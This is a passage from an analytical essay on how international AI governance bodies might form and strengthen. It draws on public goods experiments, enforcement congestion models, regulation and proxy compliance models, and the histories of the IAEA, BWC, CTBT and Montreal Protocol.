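Players can also decide before anyone joins how many members a body must have. Under a minimum participation rule, an agreement binds nobody until a stated number or share of parties has joined. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, required 55 ratifications. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) analyses such rules in almost the same game, with four players, 20 points each and a return of 0.4. The body in this game costs nothing to run and takes effect without a second vote once enough players have joined.

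If the rule requires all four players to join, a player who expects the other three to join can no longer earn 44 points by staying out. No body would form, so the player would earn 20 points instead of the 32 from joining. The rule makes every player pivotal to whether the body forms, which removes the gain from free riding. If the rule requires only three members, a player who expects three others to join does better by staying out. The equilibria with a body then have exactly three members, and the players also have to work out which of them gets to stay out.

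Under a strict rule, which requires every player to join, a single refusal stops the body from forming. If each of four players joins with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, all four join only 66 per cent of the time, while at least three join 95 per cent of the time. Whether a strict rule produces fewer bodies than a looser one depends on how much more willing it makes players to join.

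Gerber and colleagues tested this on 196 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Hamburg, in 49 groups that each played ten rounds. Some groups could form a body only if all four members joined, while others needed at least three. The remaining groups first tried for all four and, if that failed, could try again with a minimum of three.

| Rule | Rounds with a body | Four members | Three members | Average contribution |
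|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 57% | – | 13.6 |
| At least three | 44% | 9% | 35% | 9.3 |
| All four, then at least three | 53% | 35% | 18% | 12.4 |

Requiring every player to join did not reduce the number of bodies that formed. Players were significantly more likely to join under this strict rule, which made up for the greater chance that one refusal would stop the body from forming. The differences in how often bodies formed were not statistically significant, but contributions were clearly lower under the looser rule, which required only three members. Free riders, who stayed out under the looser rule, earned 27.1 points on average, slightly less than the average player earned under the strict rule, because the body they hoped to exploit often failed to form.

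Players who knew that they could fall back to three members were less likely to join at the first stage than players under the strict rule. A strict rule works only if the parties believe that nobody will relax it after a refusal. This is a problem for real negotiators, because everyone can foresee that once one party has refused, the others would gain by going ahead without it.

Gerber and colleagues also disagree with Kosfeld and colleagues about fairness. They infer from how often their players formed three-member bodies that at least half did not mind inequality much and at most a third minded it strongly. The two experiments may conflict less than this suggests, because their rules for joining differed. Volunteers in Amsterdam could see how many had volunteered before giving their final consent, while three players who joined in Hamburg could not back out. At the same return, bodies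 formed about equally often, in 43 per cent of rounds in Amsterdam and 44 per cent under Hamburg's three-member rule. But all four players joined in 36 per cent of rounds in Amsterdam and only 9 per cent in Hamburg. A right to withdraw after seeing who else has joined may therefore produce larger bodies without making them rarer, though the experiments also differed in length, running cost and location.

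### When one holdout is enough

Every player in Hamburg stood to gain from a full body, so a player who refused was either free riding or expecting someone else to refuse. A strict rule does much worse when one party prefers no agreement. Suppose one of the four players gets 0.2 points instead of 0.4 for each point in the pot. That player would earn 16 in a full body and 20 without one, so they would refuse whatever the others did. Under the strict rule, the three willing players would be left with 20 each. A minimum of three would let them go ahead and earn 24 each, and the body would still fail if any of them refused.

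The best minimum number of parties is therefore the number that would gain from a full agreement, as long as they would also gain without the rest. Nobody can be sure of this number in advance, and a willing party has a motive to feign reluctance so that it is left out. In AI, three willing governments might also gain nothing if the fourth is a leading developer that keeps racing. Setting a minimum number of parties doesn't solve this problem. Naming the indispensable parties does, but it gives each of them a veto.

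The number of parties matters too. If the four players in each Hamburg group under the strict rule decided independently, a 57 per cent success rate would mean that each joined about 87 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten parties would all join only about a quarter of the time. Real parties might be more or less willing than the students, but the rule's success in groups of four is weak evidence that it would work for a treaty with many members.

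### Paying for the power to punish

Players in Amsterdam paid for their body only if all the volunteers agreed to it. In a later experiment, reported by Ramalingam, Godoy and colleagues in *An individualistic approach to institution formation in public good games*, each player decided alone. At the start of each of 20 rounds, students in groups of four chose whether to acquire the right to punish others after seeing their contributions. Those who acquired the right did the punishing themselves, so there was no central body.

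When the right to punish was free, players took it 60 per cent of the time on average, and contributions rose as high as in groups where everyone had it automatically. All four players in a group took it only a tenth of the time, so enforcement worked even though many players left it to others. When the right cost 1 token out of an endowment of 20, fewer players took it, and contributions stayed close to those in groups without punishment. A higher fee gave much the same result.

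The fee also changed how players punished. Those who paid it punished high contributors almost as much as low ones, and being punished in one round made players much more likely to buy the right to punish in the next. Ramalingam and colleagues suggest that revenge displaced the punishment of free riders. This problem should be smaller for a central body with fixed rules, because whoever pays does not choose whom it punishes.

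Cost also affects whether people choose central sanctions, however. Ramalingam and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which players chose between formal and informal sanctions, and the formal ones were more popular when they had no up-front cost. Yet most groups in Amsterdam eventually formed a body despite its running cost. One likely reason is that volunteers there learned how many of them would share the cost before they agreed to pay it. If so, that is a reason to design an AI agreement so that nobody pays until enough parties have joined.

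*The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) reviews the experimental literature and identifies three main barriers to setting up an institution: cost, remaining incentives to free ride, and too few chances to learn. Cooperation tends to be higher under institutions that players choose than under imposed ones. But many players fail to set one up and often do badly afterwards, so Dannenberg and Gallier do not conclude that letting people choose is better than imposing an institution.

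### From student groups to governments

The stakes in these experiments were small. Participants earned about €24 on average in Amsterdam, €13 in Hamburg and £12 in the experiment by Ramalingam and colleagues. A student who turns down a body out of annoyance with a free rider gives up a few cents. A government that did the same might give up its main protection against a rival's secret training run, so it could be more willing than a student to tolerate free riders. But it could also be less willing, because a rival that stays outside an AI agreement may gain a strategic lead as well as money.

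Governments would also probably have less practice than the players, because they are unlikely to get 20 attempts at an AI agreement under unchanged conditions. Judged by its opening rounds alone, the Amsterdam experiment would have looked like a failure at the lower return, with at most two of 11 groups forming a body. But governments can talk before they decide, which the players in Amsterdam and Hamburg could not. Gerber and colleagues cite an experiment in which communication made groups more likely to hand their contribution decisions to one person.

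The players also knew exactly what each contribution was worth, so they could calculate how many members a body needed to be worthwhile. Governments cannot do this for AI, and results are less encouraging in experiments where the threshold is unknown.

Finally, the central bodies in Amsterdam and Hamburg always made their members contribute everything. In a check with 52 more people, Kosfeld and colleagues let members hold back and punished those who did. Apart from slower learning, they found no significant differences, but the punishment was still certain. If members sometimes get away with cheating, fewer coalitions are worth joining. With a return of 0.4 and a cost of 2, a member who intends to comply does better in a three-member body than with no body only if the chance that each of the others complies is above 79 per cent. For a four-member body, the chance has to be above 52 per cent.

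## How weak enforcement can sustain itself

In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, an enforcement body that is operating fines every violator in full, however many there are. Real inspectors can visit only a limited number of sites in a year. This limit lets weak enforcement persist, because each new violation makes the others harder to catch.

### Too many violators for the inspectors

Suppose ten developers have signed an agreement and each would gain 1 a year by secretly breaking it. The enforcement body can carry out two inspections a year. It can tell which developers are probably cheating from outside signals, such as a data centre's power use, so each inspection catches one violator, who pays a penalty of 3. The body catches every violator if there are only one or two. If there are more, it still catches two, so each violator's expected penalty is 6 divided by the number of violators.

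| Violators | Chance of catching each one | Expected penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 | Comply |
| 2 | 100% | 3 | Comply |
| 4 | 50% | 1.5 | Comply |
| 6 | 33% | 1 | Either |
| 8 | 25% | 0.75 | Violate |
| 10 | 20% | 0.6 | Violate |

If all ten violate, each gains 1 and expects to lose 0.6. If nobody violates, a lone violator would gain 1 and certainly lose 3. Nobody benefits from switching in either case, so both outcomes are equilibria, and the tipping point between them is six violators. Economists call the underlying problem congestion. In enforcement congestion, each violator's chance of being caught falls as the number of violators grows and inspection capacity stays fixed.

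A third inspection would raise the expected penalty under universal violation to 0.9, so violating would still pay. A fourth would raise it to 1.2, and violating would no longer pay. Once fewer than six developers were still cheating, two inspections would again be enough to deter them, so the extra capacity would be needed only for a short time.

Compliance can also break down. After years of compliance, the inspectors find no violations, and their funders might stop inspections to save money. If all ten developers then began to cheat, bringing back the two old inspections would not restore compliance, because the body would now need four.

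*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) summarises Kleiman and Beau Kilmer's work on crime, which has this structure. They show that a temporary increase in enforcement capacity can permanently lower violations if it tips the system from one equilibrium to the other. More capacity can also mean less punishment. In the example, the congested body punishes two violators every year, while the successful one punishes nobody, so the number of penalties is a poor measure of a body's strength. *Crime Waves and Revolutions* (Tabarrok, 1997) applies similar reasoning to riots, strikes and revolutions, where each participant's risk of punishment falls as more people join, even if the revolt fails.

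### Which outcome the parties reach

In *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game*, Baker and Miceli (2024) analyse how a high crime rate can overwhelm enforcers with a limited budget. They compare several criteria for predicting which equilibrium people will reach. One is payoff dominance, under which players settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them. If the ten developers cared only about their own gains and penalties, that equilibrium would be universal violation, worth 0.4 to each. But parties to an AI agreement also want their rivals to comply. If each rival's violation reduced a developer's payoff by 0.2, universal violation would be worth −1.4 to each, and payoff dominance would favour compliance.

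Another criterion comes from global games, in which each player has slightly different information about the situation. In simple games of this kind, players act as if every possible number of other violators were equally likely. With two inspections, a developer reasoning this way would expect a penalty of about 1.46 for violating, so it would comply. With one inspection, it would expect a penalty of 0.88 and violate, even though universal compliance would still be an equilibrium. A body can therefore be strong enough to maintain compliance but too weak to establish it among parties that are unsure whether the others will comply.

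The developers might all want to escape universal violation, but none might be willing to pay for it alone. Suppose the two extra inspections cost 5 in total. Compliance would be worth 1.4 a year more to each developer than universal violation, so a developer that looked only a year ahead would not pay the full 5. Paying for only one extra inspection would not stop anyone from violating. If all ten shared the bill, each would pay 0.5 and gain 1.4. Remaining in universal violation despite this shared benefit would be low-level lock-in, but it depends on short horizons or high costs. A developer that expected compliance to last four years would expect to gain 5.6, which is more than the cost of paying for both inspections itself.

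Planning further ahead does not always remove the problem. *Multiple Equilibria in an Optimal Control Model for Law Enforcement* (2002) models an authority that optimally balances the damage offenders cause against the cost of enforcement over time. The model still has several long-run states, so an authority may know that a better state exists but judge that reaching it would cost too much.

### What would break the congestion

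The tipping point exists only because the body knows whom to inspect. If it chose two of the ten developers at random, each violator would face a 20 per cent chance of inspection however many others were cheating. The expected penalty would always be 0.6, and the only equilibrium would be for every developer to violate. A temporary increase to four random inspections would deter everyone, but violations would return as soon as the body went back to two.

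This result also depends on the assumption that the body's capacity is fixed. If the body could call in two extra inspectors whenever it suspected six or more violators, universal violation would no longer be an equilibrium. The extra inspectors would rarely have to work, but they would still need training and up-to-date equipment.

Kleiman and Kilmer also find that a body can tip the system into compliance without extra capacity by concentrating its enforcement. In the example, it could publish a list of the ten developers and promise to inspect suspected violators in that order. The first developer knows that any violation would bring an inspection, so it complies. The second can work out that the first will comply and that its own violation would therefore be inspected, so it complies too. The same reasoning applies to each developer down the list, so even one inspection a year would be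 enough.

This solution works only if the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating, the order is fixed and public, and each developer trusts those above it to understand the logic. It would also fail if the first two developers on the list were state-backed and could ignore a penalty. They would use up both inspections every year and leave the other eight free to cheat.

Congestion can occur in frontier AI even with few developers, because inspectors visit sites and one developer can own many of them. With two inspections and the same penalty, five developers with one site each could never overwhelm the body. But if a single company violated at ten sites, it would gain 10 and incur penalties totaling 6 at the two sites inspected. It could profit without waiting for anyone else to cheat, so even universal compliance would no longer be an equilibrium. A penalty of more than 10 on the whole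 company would prevent this, since two inspections would be certain to find at least one violation.

### Power that a rival may inherit

Congestion doesn't explain why the parties gave the body so little capacity in the first place. Besley and Persson (2009) suggest one reason in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, which models how governments acquire the power to tax and enforce the law. In their model, a group in power may decline to strengthen the state because it expects its opponents to control it later.

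Their model has two groups, each half the population, and two periods. The group in power chooses taxes, public spending and legal protection within limits it has inherited. Fiscal capacity sets the highest tax rate the state can collect, and depends on things like trained auditors. Legal capacity sets the most protection its courts and property registers can provide. In the first period, the group in power can pay to raise both limits, but the extra capacity is available only in the second, when the other group may be in charge.

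Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on what future governments will do with the revenue. With probability *h*, a public good such as defence will be so valuable that either group would spend all the money on it, and each unit will be worth *m* to everyone. Otherwise, the group in power will keep all the revenue for itself. As it makes up half the population, each unit raised per person will give its members 2. If today's rulers lose power with probability *q*, a unit of future revenue is worth, on average,

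*hm* + 2(1 − *h*)(1 − *q*)

The group in power invests in fiscal capacity only if it expects a unit of revenue to be worth more than 1, the amount its own members give up in tax. Suppose there is no prospect of needing a valuable public good. If the group has a 40 per cent chance of losing power, a unit of revenue is worth 1.2 to it, so it invests. If the chance is 60 per cent, the unit is worth only 0.8, so it doesn't. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance of a common threat that makes a public good worth 3 per unit, the value rises to 1.02, and some investment is worthwhile even though the group will probably lose power.

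Legal and fiscal capacity reinforce each other as long as rulers value a unit of revenue more than a unit of private income. Better courts raise incomes, which gives the state more to tax, and a better tax system lets it collect more of that income. Suppose better courts raised incomes by 10 and rulers valued a unit of revenue at 1.5 units of private income. The improvement would be worth 11 to them at a 20 per cent tax rate and 12 at a 40 per cent rate. An enforcement body's funding and inspection powers may reinforce each other in a similar way. Members will hesitate to pay dues to a body that can't inspect anyone, and a right to inspect is of little use without money for inspectors.

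Some historical evidence fits the model. Besley and Persson report that countries that spent more of the years from 1816 to 1975 in external wars tend to have stronger legal and fiscal capacity today. Britain introduced an income tax during the Napoleonic Wars, when its government could raise 36 per cent of national income in taxes. But other differences between countries might explain the correlation, and Besley and Persson know of no systematic evidence for their prediction that political stability encourages investment.

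In their model, the threat of external war encourages investment in both kinds of state capacity because the groups face it together, whereas internal conflict discourages it. The groups have nothing to fight over if every government would spend revenue on the same public good. But when the winner keeps the revenue, a higher risk of civil war reduces investment in both kinds of capacity, partly because better courts raise wages, which makes soldiers more expensive.

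### How weak property rights persist

In an extension of the model, poor enforcement of property rights can last because the rulers profit from it. Some members of each group own businesses, and all the businesses hire from the same workers. The rulers decide whose property the courts will protect. If they refuse to protect the other group's property, its businesses become less productive and need fewer workers. Wages then fall, so the rulers' own businesses make more money, even though the country becomes poorer.

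Rulers who could tax all income would protect everyone's property and take their share of the larger total, but those who can collect little tax may gain more by keeping wages low. Besley and Persson show that below a threshold of fiscal capacity, the rulers give the other group no protection.

Suppose two countries have equally good courts, but one is just above this threshold and the other is just below it. In both, the chance of needing a valuable public good is close to zero, and the rulers are somewhat more likely than not to lose power. The rulers below the threshold do not invest in tax collection, because their opponents would probably be the ones to use it. They also invest less in courts than they would with a stronger tax system. Whoever governs next inherits the same weak tax system and again protects only one group's property, so the country falls further behind the other. Besley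 and Persson call this an investment trap. Unlike in the congestion example, each starting point leads to only one outcome, so the countries end up in different positions because of their histories.

Governments might have the same fear about an AI enforcement body. A government may want inspectors who can stop a rival's secret training run, but not if the rival could soon direct them. The comparison is loose because members of an international body would usually share control, while Besley and Persson's groups take turns in power and never negotiate. It fits best where one state or bloc could take control of the body and enforce the agreement selectively.

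The trap depends on rulers who care only about their own group and cannot restrict what their successors do. Besley and Persson suggest that political reform that makes a change of power less likely, or a greater risk of external conflict, could end it. In related work, they find that institutions that give more weight to the opposition's interests generally encourage investment. For an AI body, the equivalent might be voting rules that stop a majority from singling out one member. Such rules might reassure a government that fears what the body will become, which more money alone would not do.

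Capacity never wears out in this model, so a single emergency can strengthen a state permanently. An AI inspectorate would probably have to replace much of its technology every few years. An early burst of investment would therefore have a less lasting effect than the model suggests, unless it also changed who was willing to pay for the replacements.

### A weak rule that makes products less safe

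A weak body can also lead companies to make less effort on safety than they would have made without it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer sets the model's initial level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every improvement costs more than the last. In the simplest version, the product earns revenue equal to its final safety level. The results below assume that the firms split this revenue equally.

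| Rule | Safety added by base developer | Final safety | Base developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Base developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. If the specialist alone has to reach 0.40, the base developer can stop spending on safety because it knows the specialist would rather make up the difference than leave the market. The specialist does only what the rule requires, so safety falls to 0.40. By the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, while a lower one changes nothing. The most damaging minimum is therefore just above 0.375, well below the 0.50 the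 firms would have reached without a rule.

The effect does not depend on an equal split. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum just below the unregulated level will lower safety for any fixed split that gives both firms a share. They also ran 49,686 variants of a game in which firms invest in performance as well as safety. Safety again fell when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

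A rule strong enough to bind both firms has the opposite effect. With minimums of 0.50 for the base developer and 1.00 for the specialist, safety doubles and both earn a third more. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the base developer had invested 0.50, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 it had promised. The rule makes the promise credible, and the two firms together would pay up to 0.125 for it. Some companies may therefore want a strong regulator for commercial reasons.

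The weak rule can reduce this demand. Without any rule, the base developer would gain 0.0625 from the strong one. Under the weak rule, which sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, the base developer already earns 0.245 and would gain only 0.005. Laufer and colleagues also work through a case in which the firms learn about the rule and then bargain over the revenue to maximize their combined payoff. The base developer then earns about 0.37 under the weak rule, so it would lose by moving to the strong one unless it kept more than half the revenue. The specialist would gain a lot from the change and might offer to compensate the base developer. But the base developer, as the larger company, may have more political influence, and it would have little reason to push for reform.

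The model does not prove the last step, that less effort leads to less demand. It takes the regulator as given and has the firms interact only once, so nobody in it chooses whether to strengthen a rule. Minimums for both firms would prevent the backfiring, as would a minimum for the specialist set at or above the unregulated level.

The result depends on the specialist being able to replace whatever safety the base developer leaves out. That is plausible for wrong answers from a medical chatbot, but less so for a dangerous capability that the specialist can't remove from the base model, or for harm inside the base developer's own company. A weak agreement on frontier training might be useless and still not lower safety in this way.

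### Compliance that shows only on paper

Weak rules can also last because everyone appears to follow them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that decides how much outsiders can check and how much to spend on reducing harm. A business customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. The vendor pays a penalty only if harm occurs and someone has usable evidence of it. "Lock-in" in the title means the cost of changing suppliers.

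Customers will buy only if the vendor meets a minimum standard of auditability, such as a set of documents and test results. The vendor meets that standard exactly, because going further would cost money and create more evidence against it. Customers could find evidence themselves, but monitoring is worth little if they can't credibly threaten to leave. They therefore monitor less when changing suppliers is expensive, which lowers the vendor's expected penalty and its spending on reducing harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, where the vendor meets the visible standard but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

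In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing, and the best policy for society would reduce it to zero.

| Setting | Customer's monitoring | Reduction in chance of harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audits | 0.03 | 23 points | 37% |
| Low switching costs, no independent audits | 0.10 | 33 points | 27% |
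| Low switching costs, strong independent audits | 0 | 60 points | 0% |

The vendor's paperwork is equally good in all three settings, so an inspector who checked only the paperwork would see no difference between them. In the first setting, only about a fifth of harms would produce usable evidence. A weak enforcement body could therefore report full compliance year after year and find few cases that justified giving it more power. Burnat and Davidson do not model how a body gains or loses support, but this seems a likely way for proxy compliance to reduce demand for a stronger body.

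Paperwork does some good here, because raising the required standard of auditability makes penalties more likely and leads the vendor to reduce harm somewhat more. Independent audits do more because the vendor doesn't control the evidence they produce. In the example, audits would eliminate the harm even with high switching costs if they added about 0.42 to the vendor's exposure to enforcement, compared with the 0.18 that the required documents contribute alone.

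Other changes would also weaken the vendor's control over evidence. Mandatory incident reports could go directly to the regulator, and easier switching would give customers a reason to monitor the vendor. Liability for the harm itself would work even when the vendor reveals very little. None of these changes would work automatically. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors can help create a false appearance of rigour, since both they and the companies they audit may benefit from it. The model's numbers are only illustrative, because it covers a single vendor and uses no real market data.

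The central assumption is that penalties depend on evidence the vendor partly controls. Under this assumption, more enforcement reduces harm gradually, with no tipping point. The model has only one equilibrium for each set of rules, so a vendor that faced independent audits for a year would return to its old behaviour when they ended. To escape proxy compliance, an AI enforcement body would need lasting access to evidence, which a large founding budget that ran out would not provide.

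## What earlier treaty bodies show about weak and strong starts

Enough treaty bodies have started with little power or money that we can check whether a weak start lasts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, both became much stronger. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has no inspectors after half a century. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has a worldwide monitoring network but is not in force.

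| | IAEA | BWC | CTBT | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1957 | 1975 | Not in force | 1989 |
| Entry condition | 18 states, including three of five named powers | 22 states, including the US, the UK and the Soviet Union | All 44 named states | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption |
| Powers at the start | Inspections where a state had agreed to them | Complaints to the UN Security Council | Monitoring, but no on-site inspections | Trade limits on outsiders |
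| Early resources | About $4 million in 1958 | No permanent staff for three decades | Over $70 million a year by 1999 | Up to $240 million for 1991–93 |
| Later resources | About €400 million a year | Four staff | About $130 million a year | $965 million for 2024–26 |
| Main turning point | Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Collapse of talks, 2001 | US Senate's rejection, 1999 | Tighter limits and a fund, 1990 |

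### Inspectors who missed a weapons programme

The IAEA's statute allowed it to inspect only where a state had accepted the agency's help or asked for inspections. Safeguards are the accounts and visits used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agency's first general rules on them, from 1961, covered only small reactors. Its powers then grew quickly without any scandal. By 1965 the rules covered large reactors, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both wanted that treaty.

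In practice, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at a site the agency visited regularly. In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed its right to demand inspections at undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access at short notice. Each state decides whether to accept the protocol, and about 140 had done so by the early 2020s.

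The agency gained new powers before it gained more money. Governments held its budget roughly flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, by which time the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea had alarmed them. The agency therefore took on new duties with little extra money in the 12 years after the Iraqi discovery. Over its whole life, though, its regular budget has grown roughly tenfold after inflation.

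This history shows that a weak inspectorate can grow stronger, but the agency has gained more power to detect violations than to punish them. It can report a state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The agency reported North Korea for refusing a special inspection in 1993, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### A convention without inspectors

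The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no organisation to check compliance. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first such formal complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to open an investigation.

In 1992, around the time of the Iraqi discovery, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people. Governments responded by negotiating a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. In 2006 members created a support unit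 of three people, and they added a fourth in 2022.

A hidden programme therefore led to stronger inspections in one case and to none in the other. This may be because governments could extend the IAEA's existing inspectors, board and legal agreements, whereas under the BWC they had to start from nothing. If so, even a weak body is useful because governments can build on it after a shock. But the cases also differ in other ways. Iraq was a defeated country under UN sanctions, while the Soviet Union had been one of the convention's three founding guarantors. Biological work is also harder to inspect, since a small laboratory can make either vaccines or weapons.

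In 2022 members agreed to discuss verification again, in a working group that also covers six other topics. By the end of its ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of a draft report's text, formally or in informal meetings, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The talks were further from success than that figure suggests, because the group decides by consensus and agreement on individual paragraphs binds nobody if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had objected in earlier sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and in August the United States questioned wording about legally binding arrangements.

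Five days of negotiations remained, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that the whole process could collapse without an agreement. Some delegates were already asking privately whether a different treaty, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, might suit the work better.

Even complete success in December would not create inspectors. The draft proposes a further working group on compliance and verification, and CBW Events reported that delegates were still discussing what it would cover and whether any arrangements could be legally binding. Delegates also disagreed about how to pay for a proposed international cooperation fund. India recalled that members' contributions were originally going to be compulsory but became voluntary in the search for consensus. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute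 if the European Union could not, and the United States objected to accepting money from donors that are not member states. Exports are another obstacle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse transfers.

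The consensus rule gives every member a veto over strengthening the convention. If each of nearly 190 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 15 per cent of the time. Governments bargain and follow their allies, so the true odds may be much better, but a few determined opponents can still block a text.

The BWC is the clearest case of lasting weakness, but it may not be a case of low-level lock-in, because some members might not gain from a stronger body. In 2001 the United States apparently thought it would lose from one, and Russia and Iran may think so today. If they are right about their own interests, the convention is weak because important members do not want it to be stronger, and early funding would not have changed that.

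CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for biological weapons spreading less widely than many people had feared. Another explanation is that most governments saw little military use for the weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, three years before it signed the convention.

### A network without a treaty in force

The CTBT has the strictest entry condition of the four. Any one of 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, can keep it from taking effect by not ratifying it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, largely along party lines, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. That left the treaty nine ratifications short, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

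Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began paying for its monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. In 1996 they created a preparatory commission, which has since built about 90% of a planned network of more than 300 stations and laboratories. The stations monitor for underground explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

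The network is good evidence against the strongest version of the free-rider argument, that nobody will pay for a body that cannot yet operate. One reason governments pay may be that they benefit immediately. They receive the data whether or not the treaty is in force, and the stations also help with tsunami warnings.

However, early investment did not get the missing states to ratify. The US Senate had doubted that monitoring could detect small tests, and the United States still has not ratified even though the network later became much better. Nobody can demand an on-site inspection to settle a suspicious signal until all 44 required states ratify. A well-funded body can therefore remain weak for decades because its founders set overly strict conditions for using its powers. For AI, this is a reason to consider funding verification before a treaty takes effect, but also to ask which legal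 powers the body could use in the meantime.

The treaty was meant to stop nuclear testing, and testing has largely stopped anyway. Between 1999 and 2023, only North Korea announced a nuclear test. The treaty may have contributed to this, or the large nuclear powers may have had enough data from more than two thousand earlier tests.

### A protocol that grew stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members decided to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. They have since added other chemicals to the treaty.

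Several features of the agreement helped it grow. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol, so each new member made staying out more expensive and gave the remaining outsiders more reason to join, which resembles a growth threshold. A fund created in 1990 pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. If members fail to reach consensus, they can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind every member. Under the BWC, a single objection would block such a change.

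The Montreal Protocol started stronger than the Biological Weapons Convention because it had trade measures from the beginning. Its membership, funding and obligations grew together, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. This fits the idea that a good initial design can start growth that later continues by itself.

The protocol also had unusual advantages. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and a few large chemical companies were developing substitutes to sell. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, doubt that the agreement changed behaviour much. They point out that most of the emission cuts came before ratification, and they cite research by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler suggesting that polluters were already willing to make them. But companies may cut production because they expect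 a treaty, so cuts made before ratification can still be an effect of the negotiations. The argument also barely covers the later phase-out in developing countries, where the fund paid for much of the change.

### Why good compliance may mean little

The doubt about Montreal is part of a wider argument against what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school. Its members, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, found that states usually keep their agreements even though enforcement is rare. They concluded that most violations come from unclear rules, lack of administrative capacity or unexpected economic and social changes. On this view, a treaty body should settle disputes, give technical help and make states' behaviour more visible, but should seldom punish violations.

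Downs and colleagues object that states choose which treaties to sign. They give the analogy of a school board member who finds that her district's orchestras make no more mistakes than those of a district that kept its music funding, even though hers now rehearse much less. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras have switched to easier music. Similarly, if governments avoid agreements they would be tempted to break, the agreements that exist will have high compliance and need little enforcement. We then can't infer from that compliance how governments would behave under a more demanding agreement.

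To judge a treaty, we therefore need to know its depth of cooperation, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues illustrate the link between depth and punishment with two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. Each is tempted to raise its own tariff while the other complies with the treaty. If one cheats, the other stops cooperating for a fixed number of periods.

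| Tariff cut required by the treaty | Punishment needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 5% | Two periods |
| 37.19% | Permanent end of cooperation |
| More than 37.19% | No length is enough |

As the cuts become deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment needed to deter cheating also rises. A body that easily enforces a 5 per cent cut might therefore be unable to enforce a 30 per cent cut. Developers could comply almost perfectly with an AI agreement that requires them to publish safety policies they already have, but this would be no evidence that the same body could hold them to a pause in training.

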